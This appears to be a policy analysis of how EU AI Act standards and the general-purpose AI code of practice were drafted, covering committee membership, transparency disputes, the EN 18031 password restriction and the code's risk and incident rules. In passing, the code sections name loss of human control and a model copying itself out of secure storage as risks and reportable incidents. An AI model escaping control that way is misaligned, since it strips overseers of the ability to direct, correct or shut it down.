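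Commission officials see far more. Seven of them are registered as observers, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is applied. They explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft against the checklist the Commission will use for its final assessment. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

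The Commission will assess the AI standards with its own staff and the JRC, whereas for many other EU laws it has relied on outside consultants. It previously used the consultancy EY, which also has people on JTC 21, so the change removes an obvious conflict of interest. The change also means that one part of the technical level checks another, because elected politicians have no formal role between the Commission's request and the citation of the standards.

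### Whose experts they are

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to work out the membership of JTC 21 from public sources. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people whom others had named in posts or conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

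The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. It saw no reason to suspect a bias in who advertised their role, but consultants have a commercial reason to advertise theirs. If the committee had exactly 200 members, including all 143 on the list, the share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were.

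The evidence on national committees is firmer, because a few standards bodies publish their committees' membership. According to Kroet's summary in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, corporate interests accounted for 56% of the experts in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. (The UK's standards body still takes part in European standardisation.) Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These committees decide how their countries vote, so their composition may matter more than that of the working groups. However, these three countries may not be typical.

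In January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that a questionnaire launched by JTC 21's inclusiveness group in March 2025 had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be accurate. The questionnaire might class a self-employed consultant as "independent" while the campaigners count the same person as a consultant, and respondents to a diversity survey may not be typical of the committee. But the survey results are on the internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts replied or how they were classified.

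The committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of participants, but its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, gave an interview. He agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". CEN and CENELEC later stressed that JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation.

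Head counts also don't show how much each person does. An officer in one national committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. A company with offices in several countries can also join several national bodies. Another expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make similar points, and then realising that they "all have the same line manager". Both spoke to the campaigners anonymously, so nobody can verify their accounts.

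For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers could afford it. Academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money, and often became frustrated. EU funding only partly makes up for this. The Commission gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, not only those on AI.

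Gornet also found that standards bodies avoided difficult value judgements by keeping their texts general, and warned in the thesis that the committee's main standard, the "AI trustworthiness framework", might largely repeat existing legal and ethical requirements. A vague standard suits a company that wants few obligations, but on this account vagueness can come from caution and deadline pressure as well as from lobbying. Either explanation could account for the lack of thresholds in the risk standard.

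### Why the standards are late

The Commission's request of May 2023 gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025, slightly less than two years. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The experts also had to begin before the EU published the final law in July 2024. They missed the April deadline. In June 2025, the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

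Part of the delay came from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that the Commission later ruled unsuitable. Large US technology companies pushed to use it as the European standard on quality management, according to an expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted the AI Act and change the rest. By then the dispute had held up the work for more than a year, Corporate Europe Observatory reported.

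Some people interviewed for the investigation suspected that companies were stalling on purpose because they preferred international standards. The investigation did not prove this, and there are simpler explanations for the delays. Few people do the drafting, most cover their own costs, and harmonised standards had never before dealt with fundamental rights. Gornet found that having to address these rights confused technical specialists who were already under pressure to deliver quickly.

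In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The boards allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote and told it to set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.

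This probably favours people whose employers already pay them to attend, since they are the most likely to be active. It also weakens the enquiry, because comments may have to wait for the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a serious flaw that a consumer group had already identified. CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry remained open to everyone, that they had consulted the four EU-funded organisations, and that the measures were temporary. One of the four, ANEC, has since warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. ANEC was commenting on a wider reform of EU standardisation, but the October package carries the same risk.

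CEN and CENELEC published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its own compliance work. EPRS reported on 21 October that all the other standards were still in development. By then, Parliament and the Council had postponed the high-risk rules.

A provider cannot rely on the presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. In February 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had cited no standard for the AI Act. EPRS did not mention a citation when it reported the October publication, and it is unclear whether one has followed.

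### Two rulings by the Court of Justice

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, so the court can interpret it. An Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone that damaged a new building. The stone was supposed to meet a harmonised standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard. The court reasoned that although private bodies had written the standard, the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and published the reference, after which the standard had legal effects.

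The ruling also said that the Commission carried out "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. This was awkward for the Commission, which had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of standards "or the way in which they produce it". In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the result, but maintained it could not interfere with technical content that complied with the law and its request.

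*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned public access to standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their texts. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It held that people must be able to find out what these standards contain because they are part of EU law, and that this public interest overrides the commercial one.

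This right applies once the Commission has cited the standard, after the experts have finished writing it and the enquiry has closed, which is late for anyone who wants to influence the text.

The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It holds that the ruling does not cover drafts, because they have no legal effect and so are not yet law. It says the same of minutes, agendas and experts' contributions, and concluded that it must refuse access to such preparatory material to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman was more cautious, noting in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, that the court had not decided whether there might also be an overriding public interest in disclosing documents about the process. The Ombudsman's reading is better, since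 the case concerned only finished standards.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory had taken the matter to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. It also wanted the committee's minutes and working documents made public, and it called for rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups.

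The Commission replied that expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs. This is a good argument against copying all the rules, but not against publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that somebody would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

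The Commission also said that it had no documents showing the experts' employers, and that the internal platform listed only the national body that had appointed each person. It had given the campaigners a similar answer in August 2025, when they asked for agendas and minutes, saying that the department responsible did not receive these directly. But five AI Office officials can open JTC 21's folders on the platform, and according to the Commission's earlier account, the committee uploads its minutes there. EU access rules cover only documents that an institution holds, and officials can apparently read the minutes without the Commission being treated as holding them.

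The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. The Ombudsman nevertheless gave some support to the campaigners' view that the process should be more open, and encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency. The Ombudsman also made several suggestions, which the Commission does not have to follow.

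### A new law on standardisation

The Commission had by then proposed to replace the 2012 regulation that governs European standardisation. The October 2026 proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests, clarify when it can use common specifications and let other organisations contribute standards. The Commission hopes to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an overview for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, Adach (2026) notes that the proposal also includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness.

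The Commission wants to let companies use interim outputs to support their claim that a product conforms, according to The Brussels Times. If this applied to AI standards, an unfinished text could matter to companies and inspectors before the public had a right to read it, which could revive the dispute over access.

ANEC supports a limited reform. It argues that standardisation should remain a technical tool that follows political decisions. It wants the Commission to write clearer requests and set up a permanent team from several disciplines to assess the results. A clearer request could, for example, have explained what makes a risk "acceptable", but Commission officials would then have made that choice instead of the committee. Small firms want more influence over the drafting itself. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on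 3 December by SBS and two other business groups, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small companies. Parliament and the Council can still change the proposal.

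## The radio equipment standard and default passwords

The Commission has barely begun reviewing finished AI standards, but in January 2025 it overruled part of another set. EN 18031, which CEN and CENELEC wrote, contains cybersecurity requirements for connected devices such as cameras, toys and smartwatches. A nine-word note in it let users choose to have no password. The Commission cited the standards in the Official Journal but attached restrictions, so a device that lets users go without a password gets no presumption of conformity.

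### From one line of law to 200 pages

The Radio Equipment Directive, which Parliament and the Council adopted in 2014, covers products that communicate by radio. Three of its requirements concern cybersecurity, and each takes up about a line in a summary by BSI, the British standards body. At first no product had to meet them, because Parliament and the Council had left the Commission to decide by delegated act which kinds of equipment they would cover.

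The Commission made that decision in October 2021. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022) matched each requirement to a group of devices, and CEN and CENELEC later wrote one part of EN 18031 for each:

| Requirement | Devices | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm the network or misuse its resources | All radio equipment that can communicate over the internet | EN 18031-1 |
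| Protect the user's personal data and privacy | Internet-connected equipment, childcare equipment, toys and wearables, if they process personal data | EN 18031-2 |
| Support features that protect against fraud | Internet-connected equipment that can transfer money | EN 18031-3 |

The delegated act is five pages long and adds no technical detail to the requirements. In a recital, the Commission gave the example of somebody using a default password to reach a device's advanced settings, so officials already knew about the problem. They relied on the standards to specify how a device should prevent it.

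The requirements were due to apply from 1 August 2024, but the Commission postponed them by a year. The testing company Intertek (2025) reports that the standards came out on 14 August 2024, nearly a year late. On the original timetable, manufacturers would have had to comply two weeks before the final standards were available.

### The note in the password clause

JTC 13, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC on cybersecurity and data protection, drafted the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Common security requirements for radio equipment* (2024), the part on privacy, runs to more than 200 pages. Its clause on password strength applies where the standard already requires a device to check who is using it, and it has two rules:

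- **Factory default passwords** must be strong and different for every device, or the user must have to change them before or on first use.
- **Other passwords** must come from one of three sources. The user sets one before the device connects to a network, an authorised person or device sets it within a restricted network, or the device generates a strong one itself.

The drafters added the same note under each rule: "The user can choose to not use any password." The Commission read this to mean that a manufacturer could ask the user for a password during set-up and offer a button to skip the question.

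This largely defeats the purpose of the clause, because a device with no password is even easier to break into than one with a weak password. In the explanation that follows the clause, the drafters describe weak passwords as one of the most exploited ways of attacking devices and warn that malware uses them to break in automatically.

The drafters may have had a harmless reason for the note. Someone may not want a password on a home weather station, for example, and notes in European standards normally explain requirements rather than change them. But neither the explanation nor the guidance for the clause gives a reason for it.

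It is also unclear when the drafters added the note. In August 2023, the Slovenian standards body, SIST (2023), released a draft of Part 1 for public enquiry. The corresponding clause in that draft was headed "Preventing static and default values". The final heading is "Password strength", so the committee revised at least the heading after the enquiry began. If it added the note at the same time, the public had no chance to comment on the note.

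### Who found the problem

The Commission had outside consultants check the drafts. CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* describes up to four assessments: one each for a mature draft, the enquiry draft, the draft before the formal vote and, if that one fails, a revised draft. The consultants normally have 35 days for each. They can explain their objections to the committee but may not help with the drafting. If they find before the formal vote that the draft does not comply, the vote is suspended while the committee tries to resolve the problem.

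IBF Solutions, which sells software for product safety engineering, reported in July 2024 that EY consultants had assessed all three parts negatively and recommended rewording them. The national standards bodies approved the standards anyway. Under CENELEC's procedure, they should have received the consultants' report with the draft, so they probably knew of the objections when they voted. They may have preferred a flawed standard to none because the rules were due to apply a year later.

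The consultants may not have been the ones who noticed the note on passwords. *EN 18031 Standard Wins Formal Vote despite failing HAS Assessment*, an article by another testing company, Kiwa, attributed the negative result to a lack of clarity about when the requirements applied and how to test them. Neither Kiwa nor IBF Solutions mentioned passwords. Commission officials had another six months to examine the text and could have found the note themselves.

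The European Commission gave its reasons in three sentences on passwords in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025). It wrote that the clauses let manufacturers allow users to have no password, and that a device with this option would not properly address "the relevant authentication risks". It gave no evidence or example of an attack, and did not say who had raised the point. CENELEC's procedure provides for sending the consultants' reports to the committee and the voters, but not for publishing them.

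The Norwegian standards body has put the full text of Part 2 online, so an outsider can at least compare the Commission's reasons with the standard. Each page carries the case number of *Public.Resource.Org*, the 2024 judgment on access to standards. That right of access begins when a standard is cited, so nobody could have used it to find the note before the Commission acted on it.

### What the Commission restricted

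When the Commission cites a standard with restrictions, it publishes the reference in the Official Journal but specifies which parts of the standard, or which uses of those parts, do not give a presumption of conformity. This is routine for radio equipment. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2191*, which lists the cited radio standards, contains dozens of such notices. One excludes a sentence in a standard for avalanche beacons. Another corrects a frequency limit in a railway standard from 29,090 to 27,090 MHz.

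The restriction on passwords applies to all three parts of EN 18031. There are three others:

- **Explanations and guidance:** These sections give no presumption of conformity, because they contain no specifications. This has little practical effect.
- **Toys and childcare equipment:** Part 2 lets manufacturers choose among several methods of controlling access, some of which may not work with parental control. A product gets the presumption only if a parent or guardian can control access.
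- **Payment devices:** Part 3 lets manufacturers secure software updates by one of several methods, such as digital signatures or a secure connection. The Commission decided that none of them was enough on its own to protect money, and withdrew the presumption from the test criteria for updates altogether.

These restrictions differ greatly in how much they demand of manufacturers. A toy maker can add parental control and still assess its own product, but a maker of payment devices cannot avoid an outside assessment by changing the design. According to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*, a device to which the update criteria apply needs one "regardless of the design of the product". That would include a device that combines digital signatures with a secure connection, even though the Commission had objected only to using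 each method alone.

The difference arises because the Commission used the restrictions only to remove parts of the standard. That was enough for passwords, because the clause works well without the note. For payment devices, somebody still has to specify which combination of methods is sufficient. Until the committee does, each outside assessor must judge this separately.

### A home camera with a skip button

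Suppose a company sells a Wi-Fi camera that lets people watch their living room from their phone. During set-up, the app asks the owner to create a password and offers a "skip" button. Parts 1 and 2 of the standard apply because the camera has to meet the requirements on networks and privacy, but Part 3 does not because the camera cannot transfer money.

If the Commission had cited the standards without restrictions, the company could have relied on the note. It would have tested the camera against Parts 1 and 2, signed its own declaration of conformity and started selling. Anybody who found the camera on the network might have been able to watch the room or use the camera to attack other systems, but an authority that objected would have had to overcome the presumption that the camera was lawful.

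With the restriction, the company has two options:

1. **Change the design.** It can remove the skip button, or give each camera its own random password and print it on a sticker. If the camera meets the rest of the standard, the company can still assess it itself.
2. **Keep the button and go to a notified body.** This is an outside assessor that a member state has authorised. The company then has to show that the camera protects the network and the owner's privacy in some other way.

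The second option is lawful but unattractive, and removing a button is almost certainly cheaper. The Commission has written that conformity "would not be ensured" if users can go without a password. An assessor could disagree, since the restriction only removes the presumption of conformity and does not ban the design, but the company would need a convincing alternative. It might also have to wait, because only 24 notified bodies were competent to assess cybersecurity under the Directive when the Commission issued its guidance.

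If the company sold the same camera exclusively as a baby monitor, the restriction on childcare equipment could also apply. The company would then have to make sure that a parent or guardian controlled access to the child's data.

The decision took effect on 30 January 2025, six months before the requirements applied. A company that had designed its camera from the text published in August 2024 would have relied for more than five months on an option that the Commission then rejected. It could probably fix the app with a software update, but a maker of payment devices had to find an assessor in the same six months.

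### How companies responded

Companies that commented publicly mostly treated the restrictions as something to work around. Intertek welcomed the citation. Think WIoT's *New Cybersecurity Rules for Radio Equipment*, an article on a wireless industry website, expressed relief that companies could now plan and advised them to pay attention to the three restrictions that affected products. It also said that the wide range of devices had made the standards considerably harder for CEN and CENELEC to draft, which may help explain why a loosely worded note survived.

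SGS (2025), also a testing company, told manufacturers that they needed a notified body if a restriction applied to their product. Testing companies earn money from such assessments, so their calm reaction is unsurprising, but the Commission's guidance supports this reading.

According to Actisense's help page *Why doesn’t my default password work on my device?*, the company replaced its default password, "admin", with a random one on a sticker because of new EU rules. SonicWall's *EU Radio Frequency Directive (RED) Cybersecurity Instruction Reference Guide* describes a device that still arrives with the username "admin" and the password "password", but prompts the administrator to change the password before opening the settings. The standard permits both approaches, with or without the restriction. The EU rules therefore allow universal default passwords if the user has to replace them at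 the start.

JTC 13 could remove the note by revising the standard, but the restrictions were still in the Commission's list in December 2025. The incentive to revise it is shrinking because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the 2021 delegated act from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, a broader law on the security of digital products, applies in full. A consultation on the repeal drew 19 contributions, according to a Council of the EU document, and some respondents asked how long the cited standards would remain valid. The new law needs its own standards, and the first has already come out, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

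### What a restriction could do to an AI standard

Specialists on a standards committee made a mistaken choice on a matter of substance. Other specialists caught it, and the Commission corrected it without any visible involvement by elected politicians. The Commission's decision does not mention a vote by national officials either. A member state or Parliament could have objected to the cited standard as too weak, but only after noticing a short note in a long technical document.

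AI standards may be harder to correct in this way. Officials could disregard a specific sentence in the password clause, and they could compare it with established good practice, some of which the standard itself lists. The weakness of the draft AI standard on risk management is an omission. The Commission could withhold the presumption of conformity from its clause on criteria for acceptable risk, but providers would then have only Article 9 of the AI Act, which leaves those criteria just as open.

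Commission officials already comment on drafts of the AI standards, so they can raise such problems before a text is final. But consultants reviewed the radio standards before publication too, and the committee still published the note. The threat of a restriction works only if the drafters take it seriously and have time to respond, and JTC 21 is already late.

A restriction would also burden most AI providers less than it burdens the camera company. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider of a biometric system needs an outside assessor for any part of a standard that the Commission has restricted. A provider of hiring software would lose the presumption of conformity on the restricted point but could still put the software on the market without an outside assessment.

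## The code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The Commission has not yet requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models, so providers of the most capable ones can follow a code of practice instead. Nine independent experts wrote its safety and security chapter between October 2024 and July 2025. Their 40-page chapter expands on Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk in four short points.

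### From four duties to ten commitments

Under Article 55, a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave harmfully.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
4. Give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

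A provider cannot tell from this list which risks to test for, how thorough the tests must be or when a report is late. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, supplied that detail in ten commitments:

| Duty in Article 55 | Commitments | Examples of added detail |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | 3 | Evaluators normally get at least 20 business days, and some must come from outside the company |
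| Assess and reduce systemic risks | 1 to 5, 7 and 8 | A written safety framework, four risks that every provider must assess, and a report to the AI Office on each model |
| Report serious incidents | 9 | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | Protection against insiders and against skilled hacking teams with budgets of up to €1 million |

Commitment 10, on record-keeping and publication, supports all of these duties.

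Suppose a company is preparing to release a new model. It first writes a safety and security framework explaining how it will manage systemic risks. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. At least one tier must be beyond the model's capabilities.

The company then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then assess the risk again. By the release date, it must normally send the AI Office a report justifying its decision, but it does not need the Office's approval.

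As in the draft standard on risk management, the provider decides what level of risk is acceptable. The experts considered a stricter approach in their December 2024 draft, which would have had providers define risk tiers on a comparable scale "where possible" and follow any AI Office guidance on what was unacceptable. The final chapter has no common scale, so two providers can accept different levels of risk. But it restricts providers more than the published parts of the draft standard do, because they must use measurable tiers for the main risks and explain their reasoning to the regulator around the time of release.

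Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk, but Samwald and colleagues exempted any model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But as freely available models improve, the exemption will cover more of the models that companies keep private.

An article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. It also suggested that the chapter could influence practice outside Europe.

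### Who wrote it

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright, the subjects of the code's other two chapters. Three groups dealt with systemic risk:

- **Risk assessment:** Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna.
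- **Technical safeguards:** Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and has since warned that humans could lose control of AI.
- **Governance:** Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who works on technology policy at Stanford University.

Each had two vice-chairs. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was the lead author of the 2023 paper that gave 10^26 operations as an example compute threshold. People who study the risks of advanced AI therefore wrote much of this text. In the trilogues and on JTC 21, they could at most advise the drafters or compete with many other experts.

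About 1,000 people took part in the wider process, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They came from companies, universities, civil society and governments. The chairs and vice-chairs of all four groups published three drafts for comment:

- Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to respond. The chairs received 354 submissions.
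- Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December, with a deadline of 15 January. It drew 336 submissions.
- Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on 11 March 2025, with a deadline of 30 March.

The timetable was tight because the AI Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025. In the second draft, the chairs warned that an unchanged passage was not necessarily settled, because they might not have got to it yet. They missed the deadline, and the Commission released the final text on 10 July.

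Outsiders could follow this work far more easily than the negotiations on the AI Act. Anybody could compare the drafts, and the chairs added notes explaining many of their changes, though they usually attributed requests to "stakeholders" or "providers" without naming anyone. The chairs did not publish a fourth draft, so the public could not comment on the chairs' changes after March 2025.

### Which risks every provider must assess

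The AI Act defines systemic risk but does not list the risks that providers must assess. The chairs drew up a list and shortened it twice:

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
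| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, as "loss of human oversight" | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In the final chapter, loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This risk stayed on the list throughout, although the chairs briefly renamed it. They restored the original name after stakeholders said it was clearer.

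In its comment *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available models, criticised the shorter list in the third draft for keeping what it considered two of the most problematic categories.

The chairs removed discrimination from the list of risks in the third draft. They said they had limited the list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought that other laws, including data protection law and the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, dealt with them better. They did not name anyone who had asked for the change.

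This reasoning has some support in the AI Act, which defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Much simpler software can also discriminate, so discrimination is arguably not specific to those capabilities. But the same definition covers harm to fundamental rights, and a biased model can pass its bias on to thousands of products. Three months earlier, the chairs had used that argument to justify including discrimination. They could have defended either decision under the Act.

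After the change, a provider must always assess its model for the four listed risks and set measurable tiers for each. It must also consider discrimination when it lists other possible risks, but if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, the chapter does not require it to analyse the problem further.

The chairs' reliance on the rules for AI systems has also become harder to justify, because Parliament and the Council postponed those rules in 2026. The AI Act will not require providers of hiring tools to check for bias until December 2027.

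Commission officials could also have taken control of the list from the chairs. In a box in the second draft, the AI Office noted that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that did not sign the code. It suggested that the list might ultimately belong in its own guidelines. The list stayed in the code, in an appendix.

### When a provider needs outside evaluators

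Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. The chairs based the requirement to use them on their interpretation of a recital, and it became one of the most disputed parts of the code.

The first draft required providers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office or a private evaluator, before releasing a model. The chairs asked participants when such testing would be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

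Providers objected to a strict requirement for outside assessment, arguing that there were too few qualified evaluators and that it could be needlessly burdensome. They also feared that it would become an approval procedure for new models. Other participants wanted outside testing to be compulsory. The second draft was a compromise. It required a provider to use outside assessors for a particular risk unless the provider had the expertise to assess that risk itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.

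Three months later, the chairs made outside assessment the general rule for all the systemic risks a provider had identified, unless the model was similarly safe to an existing one or safely derived from one. They also made several concessions in the third draft:

- The rule would apply only from 2 November 2025, because participants still thought there were too few evaluators.
- A provider could reject an evaluator who refused to protect its trade secrets.
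- Providers could choose their own evaluators and did not have to involve the AI Office.

These concessions did not satisfy everyone. Slaughter and May, a law firm, reported that technology industry bodies still considered the external assessments "burdensome".

The final chapter keeps the general rule and drops the delay, but it is looser in other ways. Outside experts only have to evaluate the model, whereas the third draft required them to assess the systemic risks more broadly. It is also easier to show that a model is similarly safe. Under the third draft, a model with any additional capability or type of input did not count as similarly safe, so a company that added image recognition to a text model would have needed outside assessors. The final text rules out a model with such a difference only if the company could reasonably foresee that the difference would materially increase the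 risk.

The exception will probably be more useful for cheaper or smaller versions of existing models than for new flagship models. A model qualifies only if it scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk. A company that advertises its new model as a major advance would struggle to show this.

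A second exception could matter more. A provider that searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator may release the model without one, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues' example of a sufficient search was a public call lasting 20 business days. A shortage of evaluators could therefore weaken the requirement without any change to its wording.

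After release, providers must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

### How quickly a provider must report an incident

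The first two drafts contained no fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The chairs initially repeated the law's phrase "without undue delay", and in December 2024 they added that its meaning depended on how serious the incident was and whether it was still going on. The final chapter sets four deadlines:

- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.
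- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out of secure storage.
- **10 days** for a death.
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting deadline runs from the day the provider learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was directly or indirectly involved. If somebody dies on 1 March after following a chatbot's advice, and the provider learns of the link from a newspaper on 20 March, it must report by 30 March. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

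Participants welcomed the reporting commitment in the first draft, but wanted to know what counted as a serious incident and how to report one. The chairs' notes in the second draft do not mention a request for particular deadlines. The chairs probably took most of the deadlines from Article 73 of the 2024 Act, which gives providers of high-risk systems 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. Article 73 has no equivalent to the 5-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

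The chairs also lengthened the time providers must keep incident records, from at least 12 months in the second draft to at least five years in the final chapter. An investigator can therefore check whether a company had seen similar problems before.

### The dispute over industry access

Corporate Europe Observatory, which complained about the secrecy of JTC 21, also complained that model providers had privileged access to the people drafting the code. It cited workshops that the chairs held specifically for providers.

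The chairs openly listed these "provider workshops" in the second and third drafts, separately from the working group meetings that were open to participants in general. Companies that trained models could therefore argue their case in a small group as well as in the consultation, while civil society organisations had to compete for attention with hundreds of other participants. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

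There were good reasons to consult providers separately. They know how companies test models in practice, and because the code is voluntary, it would achieve little if none of them signed it. But providers could also threaten not to sign, which gave them leverage that other participants lacked.

The Commission stressed in March 2025 that independent experts had written the code. The chairs wrote that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. Neither statement addresses whether the experts heard some participants' objections in more detail than others'.

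The drafts show that providers got some of what they wanted, such as protection for trade secrets and a narrower role for outside evaluators. But outside evaluation stayed in the final text, which also contains firm deadlines that the early drafts lacked. It is impossible to tell how much the workshops contributed, because providers could make the same arguments in writing. The chairs could have partly settled this by publishing workshop minutes or by naming the companies behind each request in their notes.

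### Who signed

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page about the drafting. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Companies can sign individual chapters because each covers different duties. The European Commission explains that the transparency and copyright chapters help all providers of general-purpose models comply with Article 53, while the safety chapter concerns only the few whose models pose systemic risk. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted outside evaluators and incident deadlines but has to show in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

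Meta refused to sign the code, but Article 55 still applies to it if it provides a model with systemic risk in the EU. It has to show the AI Office by other means that it complies, and the Office may well compare its approach with the code. Refusing to sign gives a company more freedom in how it manages risk, but less certainty that the Office will accept the result.

### What the code is worth in law

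Providers can rely on the code to show that they meet their duties, but the final chapter states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Only a harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity. EPRS reported on 21 October 2026 that the Commission had still not requested one for general-purpose models. The Commission instead presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a standard.

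The difference would matter in a dispute, for example if the AI Office believed that a provider had tested its model's ability to assist cyberattacks too superficially. Following the code would give the provider evidence, but would not shift the burden of proof to the Office as following a standard would. Such disputes became more likely on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine providers of these models took effect.

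In the second and third drafts, the chairs said the code might serve until a standard was ready. No standard has been requested, so the code could remain the main reference for years. However, since the 2026 amendment, the Commission can no longer give it general validity.

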